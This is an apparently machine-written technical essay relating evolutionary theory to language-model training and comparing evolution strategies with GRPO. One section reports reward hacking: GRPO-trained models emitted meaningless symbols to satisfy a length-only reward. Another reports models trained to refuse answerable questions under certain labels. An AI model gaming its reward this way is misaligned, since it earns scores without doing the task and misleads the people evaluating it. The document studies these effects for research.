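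In a hypothetical plant population, half the plants are 10 cm tall and half are 20 cm. The tall ones leave three times as many offspring, which gives relative fitnesses of 0.5 and 1.5. If offspring match their parents, the average height rises from 15 cm to 17.5 cm, so the selection term is +2.5 cm. If every offspring is instead 2.5 cm shorter than its parent, the transmission term is −2.5 cm and the average stays at 15 cm. This is a numerical example of Godfrey-Smith's point that biased inheritance can cancel selection.

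In an ordinary training run, the population of networks has one member. Its share of the population is 1 both before and after the update, so its relative fitness is 1. The selection term is a covariance across networks, so with only one network it is zero, whatever the reward was and however much the network improved. If an update moves a weight from 0.40 to 0.41, the whole change of 0.01 belongs to the transmission term. A round of evolution strategies can have a nonzero selection term, because its perturbed copies differ from one another and contribute unequally to the next centre.

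If the population is instead the set of possible responses, the same GRPO update is entirely selection. The update can change a response's probability but not its text, so the transmission term is zero.

The Price equation does not show that the reward caused the change. Fitness in the equation is whatever growth actually occurred, so if a response became more probable as a side effect of training on something else, that growth also counts towards the selection term. Frank describes the equation as a notation for change that involves no assumptions about causes.

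Frank argues that natural selection, stochastic gradient descent, Adam and most other learning algorithms follow one law, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The force f is usually the slope of performance, the metric M rescales the step in each direction, b covers biases such as momentum, and ξ is noise. To apply the law to a single network, he starts with a population and lets it shrink towards its average. As the differences between members vanish, the statistical relation between traits and fitness becomes a gradient, and some other measure of the space's geometry has to replace the population's covariance matrix as M. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) similarly interprets the Lande equation, a standard formula for how selection changes the average values of several traits, as a form of gradient ascent in which the genotype corresponds to a network's weights.

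The formula is the same in both cases, but M differs in practice. In an animal population, M is the existing variation, so selection can't move the average in a direction in which the animals don't differ. A breeder who has used up the variation in a trait has to wait for more. For a single network, the designer of the algorithm chooses M, so the weights can move in a direction even if no other network has ever differed from this one in that direction.

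### From random mutation to gradient descent

Another way to connect evolution to gradients starts with altered networks rather than behaviours. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, study one of the simplest evolutionary procedures for training a network. A computer adds a small random number to each weight and measures the loss, an error score where lower is better. If the loss has not risen, the computer keeps the altered network. If it has, the computer keeps the altered network with probability exp(−β × increase in loss) and otherwise returns to the old one. The larger β is, the less likely the computer is to accept a given increase in loss, and if β is infinite it accepts none.

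Nothing here calculates a gradient, yet one emerges on average, as a network with a single weight shows. Let the loss rise with slope g as the weight increases, and let each mutation move the weight up or down by σ with equal probability. The computer always keeps a downward move. It keeps an upward move with a probability of about 1 − βgσ, if that change is small. The average move is therefore

½ × (−σ) + ½ × σ(1 − βgσ) = −(βσ²/2) × g

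This is a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. With σ = 0.01, g = 2 and β = 10, the computer keeps about 80% of upward moves, and the weight falls by an average of 0.001 per mutation. Whitelam and colleagues prove the general result for any number of weights and normally distributed mutations. In the limit of very small mutations, the network follows gradient descent plus random noise, and the average over many independent runs follows gradient descent without the noise. With an infinite β, the average step is still in the direction of the gradient, but its size no longer depends on the steepness of the slope.

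They also tested the result on networks trained to reproduce a sine wave. For a shallow network with 90 weights, the average of 1,000 mutation runs closely tracked gradient descent, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. For a deep network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs was nearly the same network that gradient descent produced. The match got worse as the mutations got larger. These networks are much smaller than a language model, and the proof requires that the weights fully determine the loss, whereas rewards from a handful of sampled answers also depend on chance.

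This result holds only on average. A mutation that alters all 7,489 parameters moves the network about 87σ, since the distance grows with the square root of the number of parameters. When the procedure accepts only improvements, about 0.8σ of that movement is downhill. The rest goes in directions that make little difference to the loss, and it cancels only when averaged over many runs. In a network with a billion weights, the downhill part would be about one part in 40,000 of the movement. A single lineage trained this way would therefore accumulate a great deal of drift, and an observer might mistake the results for adaptations. Evolution strategies (ES) cancel part of this noise by averaging over many copies, but enough may remain to account for some of the measured differences between ES and GRPO.

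The procedure also lacks most of evolution's usual structure. It uses one network, which either changes or stays the same, and Whitelam and colleagues stress that it doesn't need a population. They don't claim that more elaborate methods, with populations that exchange information or mutations that add new parts to a network, follow simple gradient descent.

### A version with offspring

A related proof adds reproduction. A parent whose genome is a fixed number of continuous values produces two offspring, an exact copy and a mutant, and one of them becomes the next parent. The fitter one is more likely to be selected, and a bigger difference in fitness never lowers its chances.

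The argument depends on pairing each possible mutation with its mirror image. For very small mutations, if one raises fitness, the other lowers it by the same amount. The two are equally likely to occur, but selection is more likely to keep the beneficial one. Changes perpendicular to the fitness gradient don't affect selection, so they cancel over many trials. The average step is therefore in the direction in which fitness rises fastest.

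The proof needs six assumptions:

- fitness is a fixed function of the genome;
- the genome is continuous and has a fixed length;
- mutations are equally likely in every direction;
- mutations are vanishingly small;
- the population never exceeds two;
- organisms do not exchange genes.

There are two ways to relax the limit on population size. If mutations are so rare that each one spreads to everyone or dies out before the next appears, the whole population can be treated as the parent. If mutations are frequent, several mutant lineages compete at once, and the argument fails unless the organisms exchange genes. If they mix their genes thoroughly, each mutation spreads or dies out according to its own effect on fitness, and the average step again follows the gradient. In both cases, fitness must stay fixed.

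There are good reasons not to call natural selection equivalent to stochastic gradient descent (SGD). One is that the proof doesn't establish how step size depends on the slope. Plain gradient descent takes a step in proportion to the slope, but the proof shows only that a fitter mutant is more likely to win, so the average step in natural selection could depend on steepness in many different ways.

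The other concerns noise. SGD's noise comes from estimating the gradient on a small random sample of training examples. Suppose two weights have no effect on the average loss, but every example that pushes one up also pushes the other up. SGD will then move the two weights randomly but together, whereas mutations that are equally likely in every direction will move them independently. So even if the two processes follow the same average path, traits that don't affect the score will drift differently.

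A defender of the proof can reply that gradient methods are a broad family. Adam and similar optimisers also change the step size, and few people would deny that they do gradient descent. Environments that vary from one contest to the next could also produce correlated changes in evolution, much as training examples do in SGD. On this view, the simple model captures the essential process, and the details of step size and noise seldom affect the conclusions people want to draw.

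That reply drops the claim of strict equivalence without establishing which conclusions still hold. The gradient's appearance is also not very surprising. If mutations favour no direction and are too small for the curvature of fitness to matter, only the slope of fitness can give the average step a direction, so almost any procedure of this kind would follow the gradient on average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), from a neighbouring field, usefully distinguishes three ways models can be related: they can be identical under different names, connected by a theorem that preserves their solutions, or merely similar in form. The natural gradient over fixed behaviours belongs to the second category, as does the mutation result, for averages and in the limit of small mutations. Actual biological evolution and actual language-model training are only similar in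 form.

The shared mathematical form is enough to support a prediction such as "training will raise the score". It gives much weaker support to predictions about unscored traits, because those depend on the noise and on the links between traits.

### Where the equivalences fail

For language models, the most important reason the equivalence fails is that behaviours share weights. The derivation of the replicator equation gave each behaviour its own logit, which could change without affecting the others. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives an update that matches the replicator equation under that condition, but training a neural network changes the logits through shared weights, so an update that changes one logit can also change others.

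Suppose that training on answer A raises A's logit by 1, and that half of this change also reaches answer B because the two share some weights. B's logit rises by 0.5, even if B's reward is exactly average and the replicator equation predicts no change in its frequency. If B's reward is slightly below average, B may still become more common. Biologists call this a correlated response, and the off-diagonal entries of M in Frank's law describe it. In animals those entries reflect how traits vary together in the population, but in a network they reflect the architecture and everything the model has already learned, so someone who knows only the rewards can't calculate them. Barzdukas and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the behaviours stay fixed, which is approximately true in their experiments on specially prepared language models.

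Another kind of failure occurs when fitness depends on the rest of the population. In the Hawk-Dove game, which Bouteiller and colleagues use, two doves share food and get 1 each, while a hawk that meets a dove takes 2 and leaves it nothing. Two hawks fight and injure each other, for a payoff of, say, −1 each. In a population of only doves, everyone averages 1. A single hawk would get 2, so hawks spread until they make up half the population. Both types then average 0.5. The replicator equation describes this process correctly, even though selection has halved the average payoff. Gradient ascent on the average payoff would have kept the population all doves. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) notes that the replicator equation in its general form is not always a gradient flow.

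This problem can arise when models play, negotiate or compete with one another, but not when a program checks maths answers against a key, because the score for one answer then doesn't depend on the others. Garrido-Merchán points out that a learner among other learners faces a fixed problem only while the others don't change. Variation within the population can also matter. Russell and colleagues analyse agents that can either cooperate or exploit their partners, and that stay with a partner only if both cooperated. Cooperation can emerge from an uncooperative start only if these agents differ enough in how often they cooperate. A developer who modelled the population as identical copies of its average member would therefore get the wrong forecast.

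Evolution can also keep several solutions at once, because a population may split into species that adapt to different conditions. A training run ends with one set of weights. The network can behave differently on different prompts, which gives it some of the same versatility, but all of its behaviours must share those weights. Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, also lets a population combine improvements that arose separately. A training run can't use improvements made in another run unless developers merge the weights or pass on data.

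Large mutations also break the link, because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current weights. If a better solution lies beyond a region of worse ones, very small steps tend not to cross that region, but a large mutation can jump over it. Whitelam and colleagues found that as mutations grow, the procedure stops following gradient descent but can still learn, until the mutations are so large that learning becomes too slow to be useful.

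## Controlled comparisons of population search and gradient-based training

With very small mutations, an evolutionary search follows the gradient on average. Experiments on language models use larger mutations and only a few dozen copies of the model, so the choice of method may affect the outcome. To find out, researchers train one copy of a model with evolution strategies (ES) and another with GRPO on the same task, then compare the results. ES selects among perturbed copies of the model's weights, while GRPO selects among sampled responses.

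### How evolution strategies change a model

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, report the first successful use of ES on all the weights of language models with billions of them. Each round of their algorithm has five steps:

1. The computer makes 30 copies of the model and adds a small random number to every weight in each copy. These numbers are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.001.
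2. Each copy answers the training questions, and a program scores the answers. The copies always choose the most probable next token, so their scores differ only because their weights differ.
3. The algorithm standardises the copies' scores with the formula that GRPO uses to calculate advantages.
4. It multiplies each copy's random numbers by that copy's standardised score and averages the results over all the copies.
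5. It moves the original weights a short way along this average and discards the copies.

Suppose a weight is 0.4000 and the algorithm makes three copies of the model. It draws the random numbers +1.0, +0.2 and −1.2, multiplies them by 0.001 and adds one to the weight in each copy, giving 0.4010, 0.4002 and 0.3988. If the copies score 60%, 50% and 40%, their standardised scores are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Multiplying each standardised score by that copy's random number gives 1.22, 0 and 1.47, which average 0.90. Multiplying this average by the step size of 0.0005 gives the update, which raises the weight to 0.40045. The lowest-scoring copy contributed most to the increase. The algorithm uses the same three scores to update every other weight in the model, including those that had nothing to do with the copies' performance.

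The algorithm merges the copies into one parent every round, so no copy founds its own lineage. Population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), keeps lineages separate. It trains several networks in parallel and periodically replaces a weak one with a copy of a stronger one, then randomly changes the copy's training settings. One network may have many descendants and another none, so the procedure meets all of Lewontin's conditions.

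*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) groups population-based training with other methods that keep a set of promising solutions instead of a single one. Direct genetic search over weights has mostly involved much smaller networks than today's language models. Qiu and colleagues review earlier work in which one genetic algorithm trained networks of up to about four million weights, and another tuned about 9.5 million weights of a language model but did worse than the Adam optimiser. Other researchers have used evolution to combine existing language models. The comparisons of ES with GRPO at the scale of billions of weights all use the kind of evolution that merges candidates into a single model, so they are poor evidence about what competing lineages would produce.

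### Accuracy on the trained task

Qiu and colleagues trained seven models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They used 200 training puzzles and 2,000 test puzzles and allowed each method the same number of scored attempts. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved, with GRPO using groups of 30 answers.

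| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

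ES outperformed PPO and GRPO with every model, even though the team used the same ES settings throughout and tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model. That tuning covered only four combinations of two settings.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, a second team (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) ran ES and GRPO on two of the same models and got very different results. With the Llama model of 1 billion weights, ES solved 15.2% of the puzzles, close to the earlier figure, but GRPO solved 37.6% instead of 13.0%. With the Qwen model of 1.5 billion weights, ES solved 53.0% and GRPO 56.4%, compared with 37.3% and 14.8% before. The team reports the best score each run reached, which slightly inflates the results for both methods, but GRPO's scores rose far more than ES's between the two papers. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from how the teams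 ran GRPO. Abdi and colleagues suggest differences in software, settings or evaluation as possible reasons for the discrepancy.

Hoy and colleagues also found the methods roughly equal. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 100 rounds of ES on Countdown, the model solved 75.1% of the puzzles, compared with 74.5% for GRPO. In chemistry, GRPO scored 74.9% and ES scored 68.1%, but ES reached 76.5% after 300 rounds.

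### The experiment on short answers

Qiu and colleagues also claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend). Their evidence comes from training a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to answer briefly. The reward depended only on how close the response's length in characters was to that of the shortest correct answer, and not on whether the response was correct.

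The training set had two questions. One was "3 + 5 =", for which any single character earned full marks. The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The premises imply "Yes", but the answer key had "No", so any two characters earned full marks. The test set had eight questions of similar difficulty, such as the capital of France. The team ran each setting four times.

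Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when the penalty for departing from the original model was 0 or 0.01. Larger penalties prevented this. Models trained with ES without a penalty scored about as well and produced no nonsense.

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. ES optimises average performance across a neighbourhood of weights, so a hack gains little if small changes to the weights break it. GRPO also samples each token at random, which gives it more chances to find a rewarded symbol by accident. The second explanation does not depend on population search. The ES copies always gave their most probable response, and a well-trained model's most probable response to "3 + 5 =" is unlikely to be a stray symbol. An ES run in which the copies also sampled their tokens at random would help distinguish the two explanations.

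The team also measured each model's KL divergence, which is how far its output probabilities had moved from the original model's. A high divergence was not a reliable sign of hacking. The GRPO models that hacked had average divergences of 0.86 and 1.35, while one that did not hack had 1.59. The experiment makes it plausible that ES avoids one crude hack that a modest penalty also prevents. None of the hacks tested required planning or deceiving a judge, so the experiment only weakly supports the prediction that models trained by ES will be more honest in general.

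### Drift in the weights

The two methods differ most in how far they move the weights. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 rounds of ES for each, and measured the straight-line distance between the new and original weights. ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO.

Most of this movement seems to be random. Consider a weight that has no effect on the score. Its 30 random numbers are unrelated to the 30 standardised scores, so their weighted average is as likely to be negative as positive, with a variance of 1/30. Each round then moves the weight a small random distance, and the variances of successive moves add up. For N copies, step size α, T rounds and d weights, the expected squared distance is

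α²Td ÷ N

With the team's settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30) and 4 billion weights, the formula predicts the measured distances almost exactly:

| Rounds of ES | Predicted distance | Measured distance, ES | Measured distance, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

After 100 rounds, a typical weight has moved by only about 0.0014, but the network has 4 billion weights. The main exceptions to the formula are the weights in normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.

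The model can learn despite this noise because useful moves add up while random ones partly cancel. In Hoy and colleagues' analysis of a simple slope, at most about 32 parts in 4 billion of the squared movement in one round lie along the gradient, which is about one part in 11,000 as a share of distance. Over 100 rounds, the useful part grows a hundredfold while the random part grows only tenfold.

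Biologists use a similar formula for drift. Suppose a heritable trait has no effect on survival and varies among animals with variance V. If N animals become parents by chance, the difference between their average and the population's has a variance of V/N, and the change accumulated over T generations has a variance of about VT/N. In both cases a larger population drifts less. Hoy and colleagues note that researchers have found similar random-walk behaviour in the evolution of the H3N2 influenza virus.

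The comparison is imperfect in two ways. First, drift in animals comes from luck in who reproduces, whereas the weights in ES would wander even if every score were perfectly accurate, because a copy that scores well thanks to a few good changes also passes on a share of all its irrelevant ones. This is closer to what biologists call hitchhiking, in which a neutral gene spreads because it sits beside a useful one. Second, drift in animals gradually uses up a population's variation, while ES adds fresh noise of the same size every round.

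The random walk also explains why the ES and GRPO updates point in nearly perpendicular directions. The cosine of the angle between them was around 0.0001, where 1 would mean the same direction. Adding a long random movement to any update makes it nearly perpendicular to almost everything, so the angle doesn't show that the two methods learned different skills. When Hoy and colleagues blended the two final sets of weights in various proportions, accuracy never dropped sharply between the two solutions.

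In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that ES moved the weights of four models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. To test how much this movement mattered, they reset the weights that had changed least to their original values. Accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable until they had reset a very large share. The distance weights move is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's dispositions have changed, at least on the trained task.

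### Whether drift causes forgetting

Weight changes that don't affect the trained task can still damage other abilities. After all four tasks, Hoy and colleagues' ES model had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO model had risen to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, however, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. A smaller Llama model trained with ES also lost much of what it had just learned. Its Countdown score fell from 37.4% to 20.3% while it trained on the other three tasks, whereas under GRPO it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. That comparison used one run of each method.

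Abdi and colleagues saw forgetting even when a model trained on a single task. They trained the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown and tested it repeatedly on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Under ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level. They attribute the forgetting to the ES updates being large and changing nearly every weight.

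Qiu and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that ES preserves a model's existing abilities. Their evidence was KL divergence in the short-answer experiment, where ES could reach a given score while changing the model's outputs less than GRPO did. Hoy and colleagues' results partly reconcile the two findings. On the first task alone, ES changed the outputs on that task less than GRPO did (0.21 against 0.38). Over the whole sequence, however, ES caused more change than GRPO on the tasks not being trained, relative to the change on the trained task. The amount varied greatly between runs, and measuring only the trained task would not reveal it.

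Ba and colleagues dispute that large movements cause forgetting. They trained three models on GSM8K, a large set of school maths problems, and tested them on five other tasks. Their main measure is based on 32 attempts at each question, which could hide a decline in a model's typical answer. But their single-attempt results also show little forgetting. The three models' average scores over the five tasks changed by about +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points under ES, and by +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9 under GRPO. They argue that Abdi and colleagues' model forgot because it had overfitted its 200 training examples.

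The random walk could also explain the forgetting. Because the algorithm standardises the scores, a round in which the copies differ only slightly moves the weights as far as one in which they differ a great deal. The weights therefore keep moving just as fast after the model has stopped improving, which fits the continued decline on HellaSwag. A larger training set with the same number of rounds should reduce forgetting if overfitting is the cause, but should make little difference if the random walk is. In that case, stopping earlier or using more copies should help. Hoy and colleagues found that 100 rounds per task harmed performance on earlier tasks much less than 300 did, although extra rounds also allow more overfitting.

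Settings may matter as much as the choice of method. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) studies supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and finds that a high learning rate can cause catastrophic forgetting where a lower one achieves similar gains with little or no forgetting. Researchers who test only one or two settings per method can easily mistake the effect of a badly chosen learning rate for a property of the algorithm.

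### Variety of correct answers

The choice of training method also seems to affect how many different ways a model can reach a correct answer. In the simplified mathematics, the ordinary gradient keeps favouring the more common of two equally good behaviours, so GRPO should narrow a model's range of answers. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, because a model that always solves a problem the same way gains little from extra attempts.

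In Ba and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, GRPO lowered both pass@16 and pass@32 from their pre-training-run levels in 15 of 18 comparisons. ES raised average pass@16 and average pass@32 for all three models. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory as Qiu, found a similar pattern in models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, ES typically matched reinforcement learning at two attempts and did better with more. With enough attempts, the original Qwen2.5 models also outperformed their versions trained by reinforcement learning, but not those trained by ES.

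In Ba and colleagues' experiments, ES raised a Llama model's pass@32 on GPQA from 90.4% to 95.5%, but this could simply mean that its answers became more scattered. GPQA is a science test with four options per question, so 32 random guesses would include the right one 99.99% of the time. On Countdown, where guessing seldom works, the same model reached 60.6% with ES and 61.6% with GRPO. Hayes and colleagues' maths problems are not multiple choice, so their results are better evidence of a real difference in variety.

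The cause of the difference is less certain. GRPO usually ended with higher single-attempt accuracy, so ES may have kept more variety partly because it had optimized the model less for the reward. Comparing the two methods at equal single-attempt accuracy would test this.

### Selection without gradients or successive rounds

If very different search methods produce networks with similar skills, those skills may depend mainly on the space of networks being searched. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this idea using selection alone in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). They drew random weights for small networks and kept only those that fitted a small training set perfectly. These networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent. Since random guessing does not favour one successful network over another, the ability to generalise must have come largely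 from the design of the networks and the data.

Peleg and Hein, in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), found that this holds only in part. Making a network wider helped it generalise when they trained it by gradient descent, but not when they chose its weights by guessing. Making it deeper hurt generalisation with both methods. So the search method and the space searched both mattered, even in small networks with little data, where guessing is practical.

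Gan and Isola's procedure, RandOpt, starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text, rather than guessing all the weights from scratch, which would be hopeless. In a single round, it makes up to 5,000 randomly perturbed copies of the model, tests each on a small set of training questions and keeps the best 50. It then answers each new question by combining those copies' answers in a vote. Across models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES with the same amount of training computation.

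The vote accounts for much of this success. The single best copy did substantially worse than the group of 50, while the PPO and GRPO models in the main comparison gave only one answer each. Those models also improved when Gan and Isola let them vote. On GSM8K, selection largely favoured copies that put their answers in the right format. The best copies of a Qwen model gained 31.3 percentage points of newly correct answers, of which 19.0 came from questions the original model had already solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from better answers. Much of GRPO's improvement also came from formatting.

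Without pretraining, RandOpt's accuracy stayed near zero at every model size. Even with pretraining, the smallest model, with 0.1 billion weights, did not improve. Larger pretrained models had a higher proportion of useful variants among their random neighbours, but the variants that improved one task most tended to do worse on others. Gan and Isola conclude that the choice of search method matters little once a model has been pretrained well.

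That conclusion is reasonable for accuracy on the kinds of task they tested, but the ES and GRPO experiments show why it doesn't extend to all of a model's other traits. Methods that reach the same score can produce models with different amounts of general knowledge and different ranges of correct answers, neither of which the reward measured. Knowing what lies near the pretrained weights may be enough to forecast a rewarded skill, but forecasting an unrewarded trait also requires knowing how the search moves and when it stops.

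RandOpt works like de Vries's sieve because it can only pick out variants that already lie close to the starting point. Its gains level off as the number of guesses grows. Gan and Isola suggest further improvement may require searching farther from the pretrained weights, where good solutions could again be rare.

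## Experiments on which behaviours reinforcement learning favours

A language model usually has several ways of handling a task, and reinforcement learning changes how often it uses each one. Experimenters can follow this change closely if they build the alternatives into the model beforehand. Barzdukas and colleagues did this to test their analysis of fixed behaviours, using two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Their experiments concern dispositions inside one network.

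### Alice and Bob

The team started with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, and a set of easy multiple-choice science questions. Each question was labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The same questions appeared under both labels, so the labels were unrelated to the questions' content.

The team then fine-tuned the model on 1,500 example answers. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Every answer begins with the character's name, which shows which one the model is using. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

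The team then ran reinforcement learning with GRPO on 480 questions, all with label A. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, regardless of the name. Over five runs, the probability of Alice rose to almost 1. Average accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. When the team trained on label B instead, Bob became the dominant name and accuracy under label A fell to 0.

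The model still answered the same questions under the other label, so it hadn't lost the ability to answer. Alice spread because only she earned rewards under label A, and her refusals under label B spread with her. In Sober's terms, there was selection of those refusals but no selection for them. A character who answered under both labels would have scored as well as Alice in training, but none took over because the fine-tuning had taught the model only Alice and Bob. The result therefore depended on which characters the model had already learned as well as on the reward.

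Accuracy under label A should roughly double when the share of Alice doubles, but it rose by only about half. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. They measured accuracy at temperature 0, where the model always gives its most probable token. A model that leans slightly towards Alice on a question therefore answers as Alice every time, which magnifies small imbalances. In preliminary tests at temperature 1, where the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, accuracy doubled as expected, from 0.30 to 0.60.

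The team repeated the experiment with other models and other kinds of character. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after reinforcement learning.

| Version | Task used in training | Task left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights (main experiment) | 40.0 → 63.0 | 40.4 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 38.3 → 79.1 | 38.5 → 0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 31.4 → 65.0 | 34.5 → 0 |
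| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 46.4 → 91.8 | 44.3 → 0 |
| Wrong answers in place of refusals | 40 → 65 | 40 → 15 |
| Two kinds of question in place of labels | 17.2 → 34.3 | 36.5 → 0 |
| Language of reasoning in place of names | 38 → 87 | 55 → 11 |

The last version most closely resembles a correlated response in an animal. The model learned to answer correctly under label A when it reasoned in English and under label B when it reasoned in Chinese. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct final answers under label B, but did not directly reward reasoning in Chinese. The share of answers with Chinese reasoning rose from 42% to 97% under label B, and from 40% to 95% under label A, which the reinforcement learning never used.

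Another experiment replaced the labels with years. Each of three characters answered questions dated up to its cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. The 2024 character produced 78% of answers at first. Training on questions dated 2025 raised the 2025 character's share to 81%, and further training on 2026 questions raised the 2026 character's share to 96%. Accuracy on questions dated 2027 stayed at zero because no character answered them. Frequent retraining on recent tasks could fail in the same way, because each update might fix the model's behaviour only for the period it covers.

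Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that these models are artificial. The experiments are small, the characters follow a script, and most announce their names. The team removed these features one at a time but found it hard to remove them all at once. The experiments show that training can select a whole disposition, including its unrewarded parts. How often this happens in ordinary training depends on whether natural dispositions are as separate as Alice and Bob, which nobody has measured.

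### Reweighting or new behaviour

Alice and Bob both existed before reinforcement learning began. If ordinary training also works only on behaviours the model already has, then forecasting its results mostly requires studying the base model.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for this view. They compared trained models with their starting models on maths, programming and visual problems, using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In a separate training run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems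 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, so the team read the reasoning on problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems and had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The team also checked, on only two problems, how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers, and found that they resembled the base model's most likely answers. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, whereas a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

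*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training, describes the same pattern on a smaller scale. First-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three points.

Pass@k can fall even when training teaches a model to solve new problems, because the model can lose the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems through training. Some that the model could not solve in 256 attempts at the start became solvable, but a growing number of losses offset these gains. When the experimenters updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

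Even this result could have the opposite explanation, that training only made existing solutions more common. If a base model solves a problem in 1 of every 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all of 256 attempts, so the problem will probably look unsolvable. If training raises the success rate to 1 in 100, the model has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. The problem would then probably look newly solvable, although the success rate had only risen tenfold.

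Much of the dispute therefore depends on what counts as new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. Taken literally, this standard is almost impossible to meet, because a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones. Yue and colleagues point out that, with enough attempts, even tokens chosen at random would produce a correct solution. A useful definition has to be based on what the model can find within a realistic number of attempts.

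Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests that both sides may be right about different models. Qu measures whether a model ever produces complete solutions and whether it can perform each of the steps. If it can do both, training amplifies the solutions it already produces. If it can perform the steps but hardly ever combines them, training may teach it to do so. If it cannot perform the steps, reinforcement learning can achieve little. Qu cites two experiments. In one, by Yuan and colleagues, models learned two functions separately and then, through reinforcement learning, learned to apply one to the other's result. In the other, Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished base models, which improved their results both when they had one attempt and when they had many.

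In Qu's own tests on three small models, some models could perform every step reliably but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps, the same kind of training produced large gains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the same obstacle in maths problems that the model never solves.

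### How often a behaviour must succeed

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often a behaviour has to occur before training can strengthen it. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million games, so they controlled everything the models had learned. In a typical game, the player has to open a locked chest with either a key or a hammer. The key usually works four times out of five, but in some games the lock has changed so that only the hammer works. The player can't see this change and has to infer it from the key's failures.

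If 5% of locks have changed, the probability of a changed lock after two failures is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²) = 0.57

Trying the hammer is then the better choice. After one failure the probability is only 21%, so trying the key again is better. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer at rates close to these probabilities, 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. After training, the rates were 10% and 77%. Training rewarded good choices but not accurate degrees of belief, so the models became more decisive in both cases.

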